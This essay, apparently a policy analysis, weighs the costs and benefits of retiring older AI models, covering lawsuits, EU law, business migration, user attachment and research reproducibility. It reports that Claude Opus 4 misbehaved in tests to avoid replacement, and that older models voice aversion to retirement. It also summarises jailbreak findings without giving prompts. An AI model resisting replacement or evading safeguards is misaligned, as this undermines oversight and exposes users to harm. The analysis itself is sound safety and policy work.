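Later suits make similar claims. San Francisco Download (2026) reported in January that a group of them targeted GPT-4o's design, although GPT-5 had been out since the previous August. Two more suits followed in June. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) blames a woman's suicide on OpenAI's "deliberate design decisions" about the model. In Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), a man who survived a suicide attempt alleges that GPT-4o encouraged him on the day of the attempt. OpenAI may dispute these allegations in court.

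The demands reported in the Raine case don't include withdrawing GPT-4o. The parents asked for age checks on ChatGPT users, parental consent and controls for minors, and an automatic end to conversations about methods of suicide or self-harm. OpenAI could do all of this while keeping GPT-4o. Plaintiffs in some of the other suits may ask for withdrawal, but OpenAI had already removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February, before the suits filed in June.

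The Raine case also gives some support to improving safeguards instead of retiring models. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI's systems had identified 377 messages containing self-harm content, and the parents argue that the company could have stopped the conversations. If they are right, the outer safeguards detected the danger but triggered no adequate response. A newer model might have handled the conversations better, but a rule requiring action on the alerts might also have helped.

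Even so, retirement makes more sense for this kind of harm than for deliberate misuse. OpenAI claimed in August 2025 that GPT-5 was a significant improvement over GPT-4o in reducing sycophancy and avoiding emotional reliance. When it later withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it moved existing conversations to newer models. Most users would therefore have switched to the successor just by continuing to chat, whereas a misuser who loses a model looks for another with weak safeguards. If OpenAI's claim is correct, the successor was safer. Some users were deeply attached to GPT-4o and may have looked elsewhere, but installing an open-weight model takes a lot of effort for someone who only wants to talk.

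The two kinds of harm sometimes overlap. San Francisco Download reported that Adam Raine got past ChatGPT's safeguards by presenting his questions as part of a fictional writing project, so the victim was also the person who jailbroke the model. In Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*, a stalking victim alleges that ChatGPT worsened her stalker's delusions and helped him plan violence. If so, the model harmed its user and, through him, her. She asks for punitive damages and limits on ChatGPT, including an order to stop it providing therapy. The Florida Attorney General also alleges both kinds of harm, blaming ChatGPT for aiding mass shooters and encouraging vulnerable people to kill themselves.

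### What EU law provides

A regulator could also force a model off the market. The EU's AI Act covers "general-purpose" AI models, which include large language models. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, "where necessary and appropriate". Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes this as the Commission's most extreme option, for use when a provider breaks the rules or a model poses a serious systemic risk. The Act allows fines for providers that don't comply with such a request. The Commission has had this power since 2 August 2026.

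The Commission has milder options under the same article. It can request that a provider meet its ordinary duties or reduce a risk that an official evaluation has identified. Before making a request, the Commission's AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case. A developer wanting to keep an old model on sale could offer to put current classifiers in front of it.

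The Act's definition of systemic risk may also make it harder for the Commission to act against old models with weak safeguards, though it could still try. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 93*, systemic risk is a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, and the Act defines these capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models available. An old model falls further behind that standard as newer models are released, even if it remains just as able to help with the same harm.

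Providers also have more time to bring older models into compliance. Under Article 111(3), they have until 2 August 2027 to meet their obligations for general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. That includes GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, but not GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.1, which came out a few days after the cut-off. Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* explains that a modified version of an older model also gets the extra time if that version was on the market before the cut-off. It is less clear what happens when a developer alters an old model later, for example by retraining it to refuse more requests. If the law treated the result as a new model, the developer would lose the extra time by making the old one safer.

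The EU amended the Act in 2026 but left Article 93 and the third paragraph of Article 111 unchanged. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates the amendments to 27 July. The Commission's version of the Act from that day marks amended passages, and marks none in Article 93. The third paragraph of Article 111, including its 2027 deadline, is the same in the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* as in the original text published by activeMind.legal. The amendments did delay many of the rules for high-risk AI systems and, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), gave the AI Office a larger role in enforcement.

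Most of the models with extra time will probably be retired before it runs out. Anthropic has already retired every Claude model from before the cut-off, and OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in January 2027. The deadline gives developers a reason to retire any that remain, but that reason has little to do with jailbreaks. The basic duties include documenting a model and publishing a summary of its training data, which a developer may not think worth doing for a model it was about to shut down.

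## The case for keeping them: businesses and users

Most people who still use an old model have no interest in its weaker safeguards. Companies have built software around its behavior, and some ChatGPT users have grown attached to it. Withdrawing the model hurts both groups, and a developer has to weigh that harm against any reduction in misuse.

### What a business has to redo

Switching models takes more than changing one name in a program, because the software also depends on prompts, the written instructions it sends to the model with each request. Programmers adjust these by trial and error until one particular model gives the right answers, and another model may respond differently to the same words.

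In *Prompt Migration*, Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025) describe how switching models affected their company, Tursio, whose product turns plain-English questions into database searches. Tursio built it on GPT-4-32k in 2023 and refined the prompts until that model passed every test. With the same prompts, GPT-4.1 passed 98% of the tests and GPT-4.5 preview 97.3%. GPT-4.1 followed instructions more literally than GPT-4-32k and did not fill in what the prompts left unsaid. When asked about "the last three months", for example, it could leave out the date sorting the search needed.

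A 2% failure rate sounds small, but each question to Tursio's product triggers 33 model calls on average. If every call had an independent 2% chance of going wrong, about half of all questions would involve at least one error. (Tursio's tests may not correspond to single calls, so this is only an illustration.)

Changes in output format cause a different kind of failure. Tursio's software expects answers in a fixed layout. GPT-4.5 preview sometimes used the wrong layout or added remarks such as "could not find", which a person would ignore but the program couldn't interpret.

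An upgrade can cause such problems even when it improves benchmark scores. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) put 900 public benchmark questions to successive OpenAI models, from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol. They asked each model every question 50 times to separate real changes from chance. Upgrades that raised the overall score by up to 7.3 percentage points still made the model reliably worse on up to 8.3% of the questions. The number of regressions (losses of something the older model could do) can also depend on the prompt. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) compares model families on judging how relevant a search result is. In nearly all of them, moving to a newer version caused far more regressions with a prompt based on a scoring rubric than with another prompt.

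A careful business therefore has to test its own product again. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software company Verint replaced Claude Haiku 3 in a customer-service system that handles 5.3 million chats a month. Verint first excluded any model that failed its internal checks on bias, privacy, compliance, licensing, cost and regional availability. Eleven models passed, but two of them couldn't reliably produce the required output format. The team tested the rest with up to 451 questions each, and three people graded 146 answers by hand to check how reliable the automatic grading was.

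Most of Verint's remaining candidates answered more accurately than Haiku 3, and the old prompt carried over "surprisingly well". The company's main choice, Qwen3-32B, was also cheaper and faster. But Verint has more than a dozen products that use language models, and it expects to repeat the exercise about once a year.

Switching models may take more work for firms in regulated fields. A bank that uses a model to help assess loans might need to document accuracy and fairness again for the replacement before switching. Published figures for this cost are hard to find, and Verint's compliance checks are only a rough guide because they were internal. *As AI Models Age Out, Enterprises Pay the Price* (Eddy, 2026) quotes experts who also mention staff retraining, new documentation and longer test cycles. One predicts that AI will make modernising software "10 times harder", but the article gives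 no measurements.

Fine-tuned models are the hardest to replace. A customer makes one by training a developer's model further on its own examples, such as thousands of past support tickets. OpenAI stops running a fine-tuned model when it withdraws the base model. The customer must then train a new one, but under changes OpenAI announced in May 2026, even active customers can't start new self-serve fine-tuning from 6 January 2027.

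A fine-tuned version of a model can remain available after its base is retired. Microsoft's *Model retirements* lists 31 March 2026 as the date the company retired the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o from the standard service on its Azure cloud. Fine-tuned versions of that snapshot can keep running until October 2027.

### What happens on the shutdown date

The best larger-scale evidence comes from *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026). Kim searched GitHub, where programmers store and share code, for changes that moved software off retired models. Kim matched 5,139 changes to official retirements, and 3,933 of these concerned models that the developer had already shut down. An estimated 82% of the migrations from those models came after the shutdown date. The keyword search also picked up many irrelevant changes, so two people checked a sample of 300, and Kim adjusted the estimate accordingly.

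A late migration doesn't always mean that something broke. Of the late migrations that the checkers judged genuine, 40% repaired a live service, and most of the rest were planned changes that mentioned no failure. Some failures were easy to miss because the software hid the error. After its model disappeared, one program for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

The changes were usually small. Software that only sent prompts needed a median of 6 new lines of code. Software built on a fine-tuned model needed a median of 693, but Kim found only 62 such cases. Only 8% of the migrations that named a new model switched to one from a different company.

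These counts leave out most of what Tursio and Verint spent their time on. Tursio's first migration took a couple of months, and later ones took a couple of weeks. Only 4.5% of the changes Kim matched mentioned evaluation, which suggests that many small projects switch models without testing them. We also can't learn much about banks or hospitals from public code, because they rarely publish theirs. Replacing a model therefore takes anywhere from a few minutes of editing to months of work, and the most careful firms spend the most time on it.

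### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

The best-known protest against a retirement came from ChatGPT users. GPT-4o had been the app's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, as Wu (2026) recounts in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. Most users lost access to GPT-4o immediately. OpenAI had asked the model to write its own eulogy during the GPT-5 launch demonstration.

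Within hours of GPT-4o's removal, people were posting petitions and farewells under the hashtag #Keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) cites a student who told Sam Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days. Altman then promised "plenty of notice" before any future retirement, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month* (2026). OpenAI later said some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming and preferred the model's warmth.

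The restored service differed slightly from the old one, because from September OpenAI could pass sensitive conversations to a different model. On 29 January 2026, the company announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users only 15 days' notice.

The 0.1% daily-use figure OpenAI cited for its decision probably understates demand, because only paying users could choose the model. If OpenAI counted all ChatGPT users, and one in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of paying users. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so even 0.1% is hundreds of thousands of people.

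OpenAI gave organisations longer to adjust, letting business, enterprise and education customers keep GPT-4o in Custom GPTs until 3 April. Custom GPTs are chatbots that customers set up for a particular purpose.

The January announcement made no changes to the API. However, OpenAI had told developers in November that it would remove "chatgpt-4o-latest", the API name for the version that ChatGPT used, and it did so on 17 February. Wu notes that the newest fixed snapshot of GPT-4o left in the API dated from November 2024. A user who opened a developer account to get GPT-4o back would therefore have found an earlier version than the one they had used in ChatGPT.

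### What the protesters said

Lai collected 1,482 English-language posts from X that used the hashtag between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read and coded all of them. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or source of comfort, and 13% described relying on it for work. Some posts did both, and more than half fit none of the study's categories. People who described the change as "forced" on them often demanded rights as well, but only 31 posts used language that strong.

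Wu's sample is much larger and covers August 2025 to March 2026. It contains 61,846 original posts in 38 languages, which Wu sorted by theme and argument using GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model the posts were about. Of the 22,879 posts that gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% its style and the quality of its answers, and 28% the lack of an equal replacement. Only 11% cited personalised help or a history of working together. (A post could give two reasons.)

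Both studies describe committed protesters rather than typical users. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, so a small number of people wrote most of them. People may also exaggerate their grief for effect in public posts. The studies are still good evidence that the main loss for this group was personal. People who miss a companion have no fix equivalent to a company rewriting its prompt for a new model.

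### Whether notice and help are enough

Supporters of retirement can accept all of this and answer that dependence justifies notice and help with the move, but not indefinite access. For businesses, the evidence mostly supports them. Switching took Tursio and Verint time and effort, but GPT-4.1 passed every test after Tursio rewrote its prompts, and Verint ended up with a better and cheaper product.

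The amount of notice matters, though. Tursio's first migration took about as long as the 60 days that Anthropic guarantees, and a firm that also needs a regulator's approval could take longer. Longer notice also doesn't ensure that customers move in time, as some of Kim's results show:

| Withdrawn product | Notice (days) | Changes counted | Share made after shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 60 | 218 | 86% |
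| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 76 | 335 | 91% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 181 | 85 | 59% |
| GPT-4 vision preview | 183 | 113 | 97% |
| GPT-4o realtime preview (for speech) | 234 | 105 | 71% |
| OpenAI's Assistants API | 365 | 217 | 14% |

A full year's notice seems to have worked well for the Assistants API, but that was a set of tools for building chatbots, not a model. Replacing it meant rewriting code, which may have made developers plan ahead. Users of the GPT-4 vision preview had six months' notice, and almost all of them still moved late. Kim suggests putting warnings in API responses, because an email may go to a contractor who set up the account and has since left.

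Microsoft moves many customers to the replacement model automatically. When it retired two GPT-4o snapshots in March 2026, it switched standard deployments to GPT-5.1. This avoids an outage but could leave a business running a model it hasn't tested. Customers can turn off the automatic upgrade, but then their software stops working on the retirement date.

Longer notice also increases the safety risk. If customers get six months to prepare, misusers can exploit the old model's weaker safeguards during that time. Microsoft, like OpenAI, reserves the right to shorten the notice for a model with security or compliance problems.

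Advance notice helps people attached to GPT-4o less. They had it back for six months after the first removal, yet posting in Wu's sample peaked around the final retirement. The extra time evidently didn't reconcile the most committed users to losing the model. Lai suggests other help, such as archives or ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new model, but these may not satisfy someone who sees the new model as a stranger.

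That still doesn't establish a right to indefinite access. A company that had to keep every model someone loved could never retire a popular one, and the attachment may be harmful, as the lawsuits over GPT-4o allege. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of several GPT generations, cites a researcher's warning that a model built for emotional attunement can lead its users to resist its withdrawal. The users' best complaint is that OpenAI gave developers 91 days' notice before retiring "chatgpt-4o-latest" but gave ChatGPT users 15 days for essentially the same model.

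### Closing an old model to new customers

A developer can also close an old model to new customers only. OpenAI did this with the first GPT-4 snapshot in January 2024 and with GPT-4-32k that June. Existing users of the snapshot kept access for more than two years, until March 2026.

Microsoft applies the rule routinely on Azure. It closes a model to new customers 12 months after launch and retires it at 18 months, with no extensions. During the last six months, existing customers can still create new deployments of the model. Microsoft counts a subscription (roughly, a billing account) as an existing customer if it has ever deployed that exact version.

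Such a rule keeps out misusers who open new accounts, but not those who already have access. Under Microsoft's definition, a patient misuser could deploy each new model once, do nothing suspicious, and still have access when that model became the easiest to exploit. The 12-month wait also leaves a long gap, since a successor often arrives much sooner. GPT-5.1, for example, came out about three months after GPT-5.

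Stolen accounts are a more serious weakness. A thief who takes an existing customer's API key (the password that its software uses) also gets that customer's access to old models. In a lawsuit filed in December 2024, Microsoft alleged that a group had used stolen keys to enter customers' Azure accounts and generate images that its safeguards were meant to block. Some existing customers may also be resellers that pass on requests from the public, which would let people misuse old models without stealing a key.

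Even so, closing a model to newcomers would probably reduce casual misuse, and existing customers would lose nothing. It could also make monitoring easier, because a sudden change in an established customer's requests should stand out more when no new accounts are arriving. Nobody seems to have measured either effect. This restriction would do less to prevent harm to users themselves, since the people most attached to a model like GPT-4o would still have it.

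OpenAI's offer of dedicated capacity after shutdown is narrower still. Some customers may be able to reserve computing power for a retired model through the company's sales team. If they pay the full cost, the developer no longer has to cover the expense of running a model that few people use. Anyone wanting to misuse the model would have to get through the sales process or steal an access key from one of the few customers. The price would also show how much a business needs the old model, because a firm that could switch cheaply would have little reason to pay it.

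## The case for keeping them: research

A researcher studying an old model can't replace it with another one that does the same job, as a business could, because experiments on a different model answer a different question.

### What researchers use old models for

The most obvious use for older models is repeating published experiments, although some findings hold up without this. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, distinguish research that needs a stable model from research that doesn't. A correct proof written by a model stays correct after the model is gone. But a claim about how well a model performs, how it compares with another or why it behaves as it does assumes that the model would behave similarly if run again, which nobody can check after it is retired.

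Researchers also use old models to measure change. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of how well GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 recognise prime numbers, in which scores changed by as much as 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. OpenAI has withdrawn both versions of GPT-3.5 and scheduled the last of the GPT-4 versions for withdrawal in October 2026, so anyone who doubts the result can no longer run new tests on any of them.

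Researchers can also compare several generations of models to see when a behaviour appeared. Fiora Starlight (2026), in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, reports that older Claude models express more aversion to their own retirement than newer ones. Whatever those statements mean, nobody could have found the trend by questioning only the newest model.

Old models also help researchers judge new safeguards and new jailbreaks. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak of Fable 5 had added almost no risk because older models, including Haiku 4.5, could produce the same results. Outsiders can check this only while they can still use those models. They also need that access to test independently whether older models are easier to jailbreak, and by how much.

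Researchers could do some of this work before the shutdown date. But peer review can easily take longer than the 60 days' notice that Anthropic guarantees, so a reviewer may ask for an extra experiment on a model that no longer runs. Researchers also can't test for behaviour that nobody has noticed yet. vale.rocks' *AI Model History is Being Lost*, a personal essay, predicts that people will discover characteristics they wish they could look for in older models.

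### A result nobody can repeat

In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) tried to rerun a study by Ahmed and colleagues on summarising computer code. Ahmed's team tested whether a model describes code better when the prompt includes extra information about the code, extracted by a program. They tested three kinds of information in six programming languages. The baseline prompt only showed the model similar examples.

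Most of the experiments used a version of Codex, OpenAI's early model for writing code, including those that tested each kind of information separately, so nobody can now check how much each kind contributed. Another part of the study compared three models on three languages, and only GPT-3.5 Turbo was still available. Angermeir and colleagues reran the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiments 30 times, for about $30 in total. The table shows the original scores for prompts with all the extra information, alongside the range that covered 95% of the rerun results. Higher scores are better.

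| Language | Original score | Range in the rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Java | 16.96 | 18.95 to 19.63 |
| Python | 16.38 | 14.51 to 15.49 |
| PHP | 19.99 | 16.62 to 17.01 |

All three original scores fall outside the range. The practical advice changed too, because the extra information still helped slightly in Java, but the baseline prompt now did better in Python and PHP.

Ahmed's team hadn't recorded which version of GPT-3.5 Turbo they used, so Angermeir and colleagues had to pick one for their rerun. They suspect that their version was newer and needed different prompts, but the original scores could also have been wrong. Someone with the original model could tell which explanation is right. The rerun probably can't be repeated now either, because OpenAI scheduled GPT-3.5 Turbo for shutdown in October 2026.

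Retired models are only one of several obstacles to repeating a study. Of the 85 papers that Angermeir and colleagues examined, 35 shared no code or data and another 15 shared too little to be usable. Among the 18 that looked repeatable at first, five depended on retired models, six had missing files and six had problems with software versions. Authors can prevent most of the other problems themselves, but only the developer can bring back a retired model.

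### The Codex dispute

OpenAI announced on Monday 20 March 2023 that it would end support for Codex that Thursday. It told users to switch to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time and was supposed to give better programming results, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead*.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan objected in AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models*. They replied that GPT-3.5 was worse than Codex in some settings, and that a better model wouldn't solve the problem anyway. If an experiment gives a different result on a newer model, a researcher can't tell whether the models differ or the original paper was flawed. They found 96 computer science preprints that mentioned Codex in their abstracts, and thought this was probably an undercount because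 it left out papers published elsewhere. (Some of the 96 may only have discussed Codex without running experiments on it.)

OpenAI responded by offering researchers continued access. Kapoor and Narayanan called the process opaque, because applicants had to fill in a form and wait for a decision without knowing who counted as a researcher or how many people the company would approve. The access was also only "for a limited period of time", which seems to have been about nine months.

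Kapoor and Narayanan also worried that OpenAI would keep dated snapshots of its newer models for only three months, but the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 was available for 40 months. That is long enough to finish most studies, but not long enough for people to return to them years later.

### How many papers rely on retired models

In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) searched the abstracts of biomedical papers published from 2022 to March 2026 for named models. They counted 8,931 uses of the 50 most common models across 5,242 papers. In 2.9% of these uses, the model had already been retired when the paper came out. The share rises to 41.6% when models due to be retired within two years of publication are included. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was an extreme case, with 57 of the 172 papers that used it appearing after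 its retirement.

The 41.6% figure is already too low. Wolfrath and colleagues checked retirement dates in July 2026, when GPT-4o, with 1,318 uses, had no end date in the API. OpenAI has since set one for January 2027, less than two years after most of those papers probably appeared. About 72% of all the uses in the count come from papers published since the start of 2025. If that also holds for GPT-4o, the overall share rises to about 52%. (The team used a GPT-4o snapshot to read the abstracts, so their own study will soon be among those that nobody can repeat exactly.)

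These numbers count the experiments that people can't repeat, or soon won't be able to, whether or not anyone would want to. Angermeir and colleagues note that software engineering, for example, has little tradition of repeating other people's work. Most of the loss probably comes from a much smaller number of important or disputed papers, but nobody can be sure in advance which ones those will be.

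Wolfrath and colleagues recommend open-weight models for work that has to remain repeatable, since researchers can store a copy of the files. This works only if someone stores them and has the hardware to run them. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, used open-weight models hosted by a company. By 17 August 2026, about ten weeks after the experiments, the company had stopped serving ten of the fifteen models named in the study. Other people can still run downloaded copies, but one of the ten has 671 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary computer.

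Sarkar had saved 293 of the models' raw outputs, which let others check much of the analysis. Any researcher can easily save outputs, but they don't show how a model would have responded to a new question. Open-weight models are also no substitute when the research is about Claude or GPT-4o itself.

### Whether retirement carries risks of its own

In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers future models that Anthropic uses heavily inside the company. When it retires a model, Anthropic writes a report on the model's deployment and interviews the model about its development and use. It records any preferences the model expresses about future models, but doesn't promise to act on them.

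Anthropic tried the interview process on Claude Sonnet 3.6, whose responses were mostly neutral about its retirement but included requests for a standard interview procedure and more support for users attached to particular models. Anthropic then introduced a standard procedure and a support page.

Anthropic lists four downsides of retiring models: lost research, harm to attached users, safety risks, and risks to the models' own welfare. The safety concern comes from tests using fictional scenarios, in which Claude Opus 4 sometimes misbehaved to avoid being replaced. It argued hardest for its survival when its replacement didn't share its values. Anthropic hopes that preserving weights and interviewing models will make retirement less alarming to future models. It calls the welfare concern the most speculative, because that concern depends on whether models have preferences or experiences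 that matter morally.

Critics disagree about both reasons. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, quotes Willison as calling two of the four reasons "bizarre science fiction", although Willison strongly supports archiving the weights. Haggstrom, in *On model weight preservation*, takes the welfare concern seriously but rejects the safety one. He thinks a company that has to choose its policies to avoid provoking an AI shouldn't have deployed that AI.

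Haggstrom also thinks preservation could sometimes be reckless. A company might discover after release that a model is extremely good at designing biological weapons. While the weights exist, someone could steal them, or an AI could copy them out of the company. A reader replied that the company could keep such a model offline in a secure facility for safety researchers to study. That would remove much of the risk, but customers could no longer use the model.

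Fiora Starlight argues in an essay for the research lab Anima Labs that retirements damage models' alignment, meaning how well their behaviour fits what people want. But Starlight also suggests that newer models express less aversion to retirement because they have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with their developer. If both aversion and its absence are evidence of harm, it's hard to see what result would count against the theory.

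Even if Anthropic is right about these risks, they are a weak reason to keep a model with poor safeguards on sale. The company eventually retires its models anyway, and it can preserve the weights and interview the model without letting the public use it.

### Claude Opus 3 after its retirement

Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full process. Anthropic made an exception by keeping it available after its retirement on 5 January 2026, both to all paying subscribers in the Claude app and to developers who applied for API access. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* promises to grant these applications "liberally". Because Opus 3 had said in its interview that it wanted to keep sharing its reflections, Anthropic also set up a newsletter to publish the model's weekly essays for at least three months.

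Anthropic chose Opus 3 because many users loved it and researchers found it unusually interesting. The company also considered it its best-aligned model when it came out in March 2024, and praised its honesty and emotional sensitivity. The announcement doesn't mention weak safeguards. The critics in The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* object to the newsletter and the talk of preferences, which they think encourage vulnerable people to believe chatbots are conscious.

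Anthropic didn't promise to do the same for other models. The December 2026 version of its deprecation page doesn't mention the exception and recommends that API customers replace Opus 3 with Opus 4.8.

This arrangement looks backwards for preventing misuse, because anyone who pays for a subscription can use Opus 3, a model from early 2024, while researchers have to apply for API access. However, Anthropic can write the system prompt in the app, and how much the public access matters depends partly on how Opus 3 performs in jailbreak tests.

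The app is worse for research than direct access to the model. Michaelov and colleagues explain that when a company surrounds a model with hidden instructions and filters, outsiders can't tell which part of the system produced a given answer. Adding current safeguards to an old model would protect the public but make the model less useful to study. Many researchers would want the model without those safeguards, as would people who intend to misuse it.

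### Access for vetted researchers

One compromise is to withdraw an old model from the public but keep it available to approved researchers. Johnson and Obradovich (2024) call for something similar in *New methods for deprecating artificial intelligence systems will preserve history*, balancing developers' interest in restricting outdated models against the needs of science. Sarkar reports that when OpenAI withdrew a model called text-davinci-003, Johnson and Obradovich could no longer rerun the prompts from their own published study.

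They suggest charging researchers for access and the monitoring that goes with it, which they think would discourage people with no good reason to use the model. vale.rocks objects that this would limit access to those with money. Price is also a poor test of intentions, since a criminal group may afford more than a graduate student can. They also propose that a public body or other third party host the old models, but vale.rocks doubts there would be enough demand to pay for it.

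Antra, a co-founder of Anima Labs, estimated the cost of running Opus 3 in *economics of claude 3 inference*, a post written after Anthropic announced the model's retirement. One set of machines might cost Anthropic $25,000 a month and handle about 20 conversations at a time. That would serve around 250 heavy users if they worked at unrelated times, but only about 25 once Antra allowed for users sharing working hours, working in bursts and following the same trends.

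Large automated experiments put more strain on the machines. Antra calculates that a typical one would occupy a full set of machines for 13 hours, but its post counts 80,000 requests, while the experiment it describes, with 400 samples for each of about 20 variations, would need only 8,000. All of these figures are guesses, since Anthropic publishes none.

According to Antra, Anthropic reviews applications mainly to ration computing capacity. Antra proposes automatic sign-up for anyone who accepts a limit of about five requests a minute, with a waiting list to control numbers. This might solve the capacity problem, but it would do little about misuse. Five requests a minute is 7,200 a day, which is plenty for someone who needs only one working answer. A scheme meant to keep misusers out would have to check who people are and what they want the model for, even if computing capacity were unlimited.

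With both Codex and Opus 3, the developer decided who got access, which is a problem when the applicant is a critic. A company facing lawsuits over GPT-4o has an obvious reason to refuse someone who wants to test how the model responds to suicidal users, and vale.rocks gives the similar example of a journalist working on an exposé. Antra says that even without deliberate refusals, the effort of applying puts off many independent researchers.

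Antra's longer-term solution is an independent non-profit that would hold the weights and run the models for researchers. But the developer would have to trust another organisation with its trade secrets, and the weights could be stolen from two places instead of one. A simpler option might be for the developer to keep running the model while an outside panel, perhaps of university researchers, decided who could use it. The panel could reject applicants with no plausible project, and the company couldn't veto its critics. The company could still see what approved researchers typed into the model, though, which someone preparing a critical report might not want.

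## Whether older models are easier to jailbreak

The risk of keeping a model like Claude Opus 3 available depends partly on how easily people can jailbreak it. In most measurements, older models are easier to jailbreak than newer ones, though in one comparison the newer model did worse. The difference varies widely with the company, the kind of harm and the size of the model.

### The Claude test of August 2026

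In the most direct test, the technology news site TechCrunch asked Claude Opus 4.6 ten times in August 2026 for explicit sexual text, which Anthropic's rules forbid. The model, then only six months old, complied every time. According to Begeek's *Claude : des garde-fous sexuels faciles à contourner* (2026), a French account of the test, this took little persuasion.

An independent researcher in the UK also developed a jailbreak that takes several exchanges. It worked on Opus 3 and Haiku 4.5, but the newer models, from Opus 4.7 to Opus 5, resisted it. The method succeeded in five tests. In another scenario, a model refused at first but complied once the tester applied the method.

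The comparison is useful because all the models come from one company and faced the same kind of request, but it doesn't show steady improvement from older models to newer ones. Opus 3 is two years older than Opus 4.6, yet both failed, and the change seems to have come between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. That looks more like a deliberate fix than a gradual trend. It also means that a model's safeguards can be weaker than its successor's within months of its release.

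Ten requests is a small sample, so the true compliance rate for Opus 4.6 could be well below 100%. A model that complied with three in four requests on average would still comply with all ten about 6% of the time. A lower rate would hardly matter to someone who wants the text, because they could ask again.

Opus 4.6 also still gets substantial use. Dubach (2026), in *Claude Opus 4.6*, notes that it was still available in November and that Anthropic won't retire it before 5 February 2027. Begeek cites figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, showing about 1.17 million requests to Opus 4.6 on one day in August. These requests averaged about 39,000 tokens each, far more than an ordinary chat message, so much of this traffic is probably software doing long jobs such as coding, and withdrawing the model would have disrupted many customers with no interest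 in its refusals.

The researcher told Anthropic about the gap between its rules and the models' behaviour by email and through its bug bounty programme, which rewards people who report flaws. He reportedly received only automatic replies. Anthropic had promised not to change the weights of Opus 4.6, but it could still have responded by adding a classifier.

### What sexual text shows about weapons and hacking

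According to Begeek, Anthropic answered that a failure of this kind doesn't prove equivalent weaknesses in far more dangerous fields such as cyberattacks or biology. The company had explained in July that forbidden content ranges from benign to harmful, and that it sometimes responds to the least serious cases only by increasing its monitoring. It also says sexual or romantic uses make up less than 0.1% of conversations.

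Anthropic has an obvious interest in saying so, but independent tests support the general point. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Davies about his team's work at the UK AI Security Institute, describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harms. Someone who tested only the other harms would have concluded that the model had almost no protection. Likewise, Opus 4.6 could write erotica on request and still be hard to jailbreak for help with a virus.

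The reassurance is weaker for hacking. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested more than 30 leading models since late 2023, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers those released up to October 2025. AISI often found it much easier to jailbreak models for harms other than biological misuse. It suggests that developers can defend a category more easily when few people have an innocent reason to ask about it. Few people need help making a pathogen more dangerous, but security engineers routinely look for vulnerabilities in software, so a developer that blocks every such request loses legitimate customers. Anthropic and OpenAI have since added protections against cyber misuse to their strongest models, which may have narrowed the gap between cyber and biological safeguards.

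The sexual-content test therefore shows that the older models' refusals were weaker in one category and that no outer safeguard made up for it. It doesn't show how Opus 4.6 would respond to a request about a nerve agent. Testing that would require questions about nerve agents and someone qualified to judge the answers.

The result still matters for harm to users themselves. The researcher worries mostly about children and teenagers. Anthropic requires users to be 18, but in a 2025 Pew survey, 3% of Americans aged 13 to 17 said they had used Claude. Colorado recently passed a law requiring companies that run chatbots to estimate users' ages and prevent explicit sexual content when they know the user is a minor. According to Begeek, an easy jailbreak could make it harder for a company to argue that it took the technically feasible measures. That argument is harder still if the company also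 sells a newer model that resists the jailbreak, because the newer model is evidence of what was feasible.

### Ten minutes against seven hours

The largest measured gap between generations comes from AISI's tests of biological misuse. An expert tried to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of harmful requests, for each of two leading systems released six months apart. This took 10 minutes on the older system, because the expert could use a weakness that was already public. It took more than seven hours on the newer one, about forty times as long, and the expert had to invent a new jailbreak.

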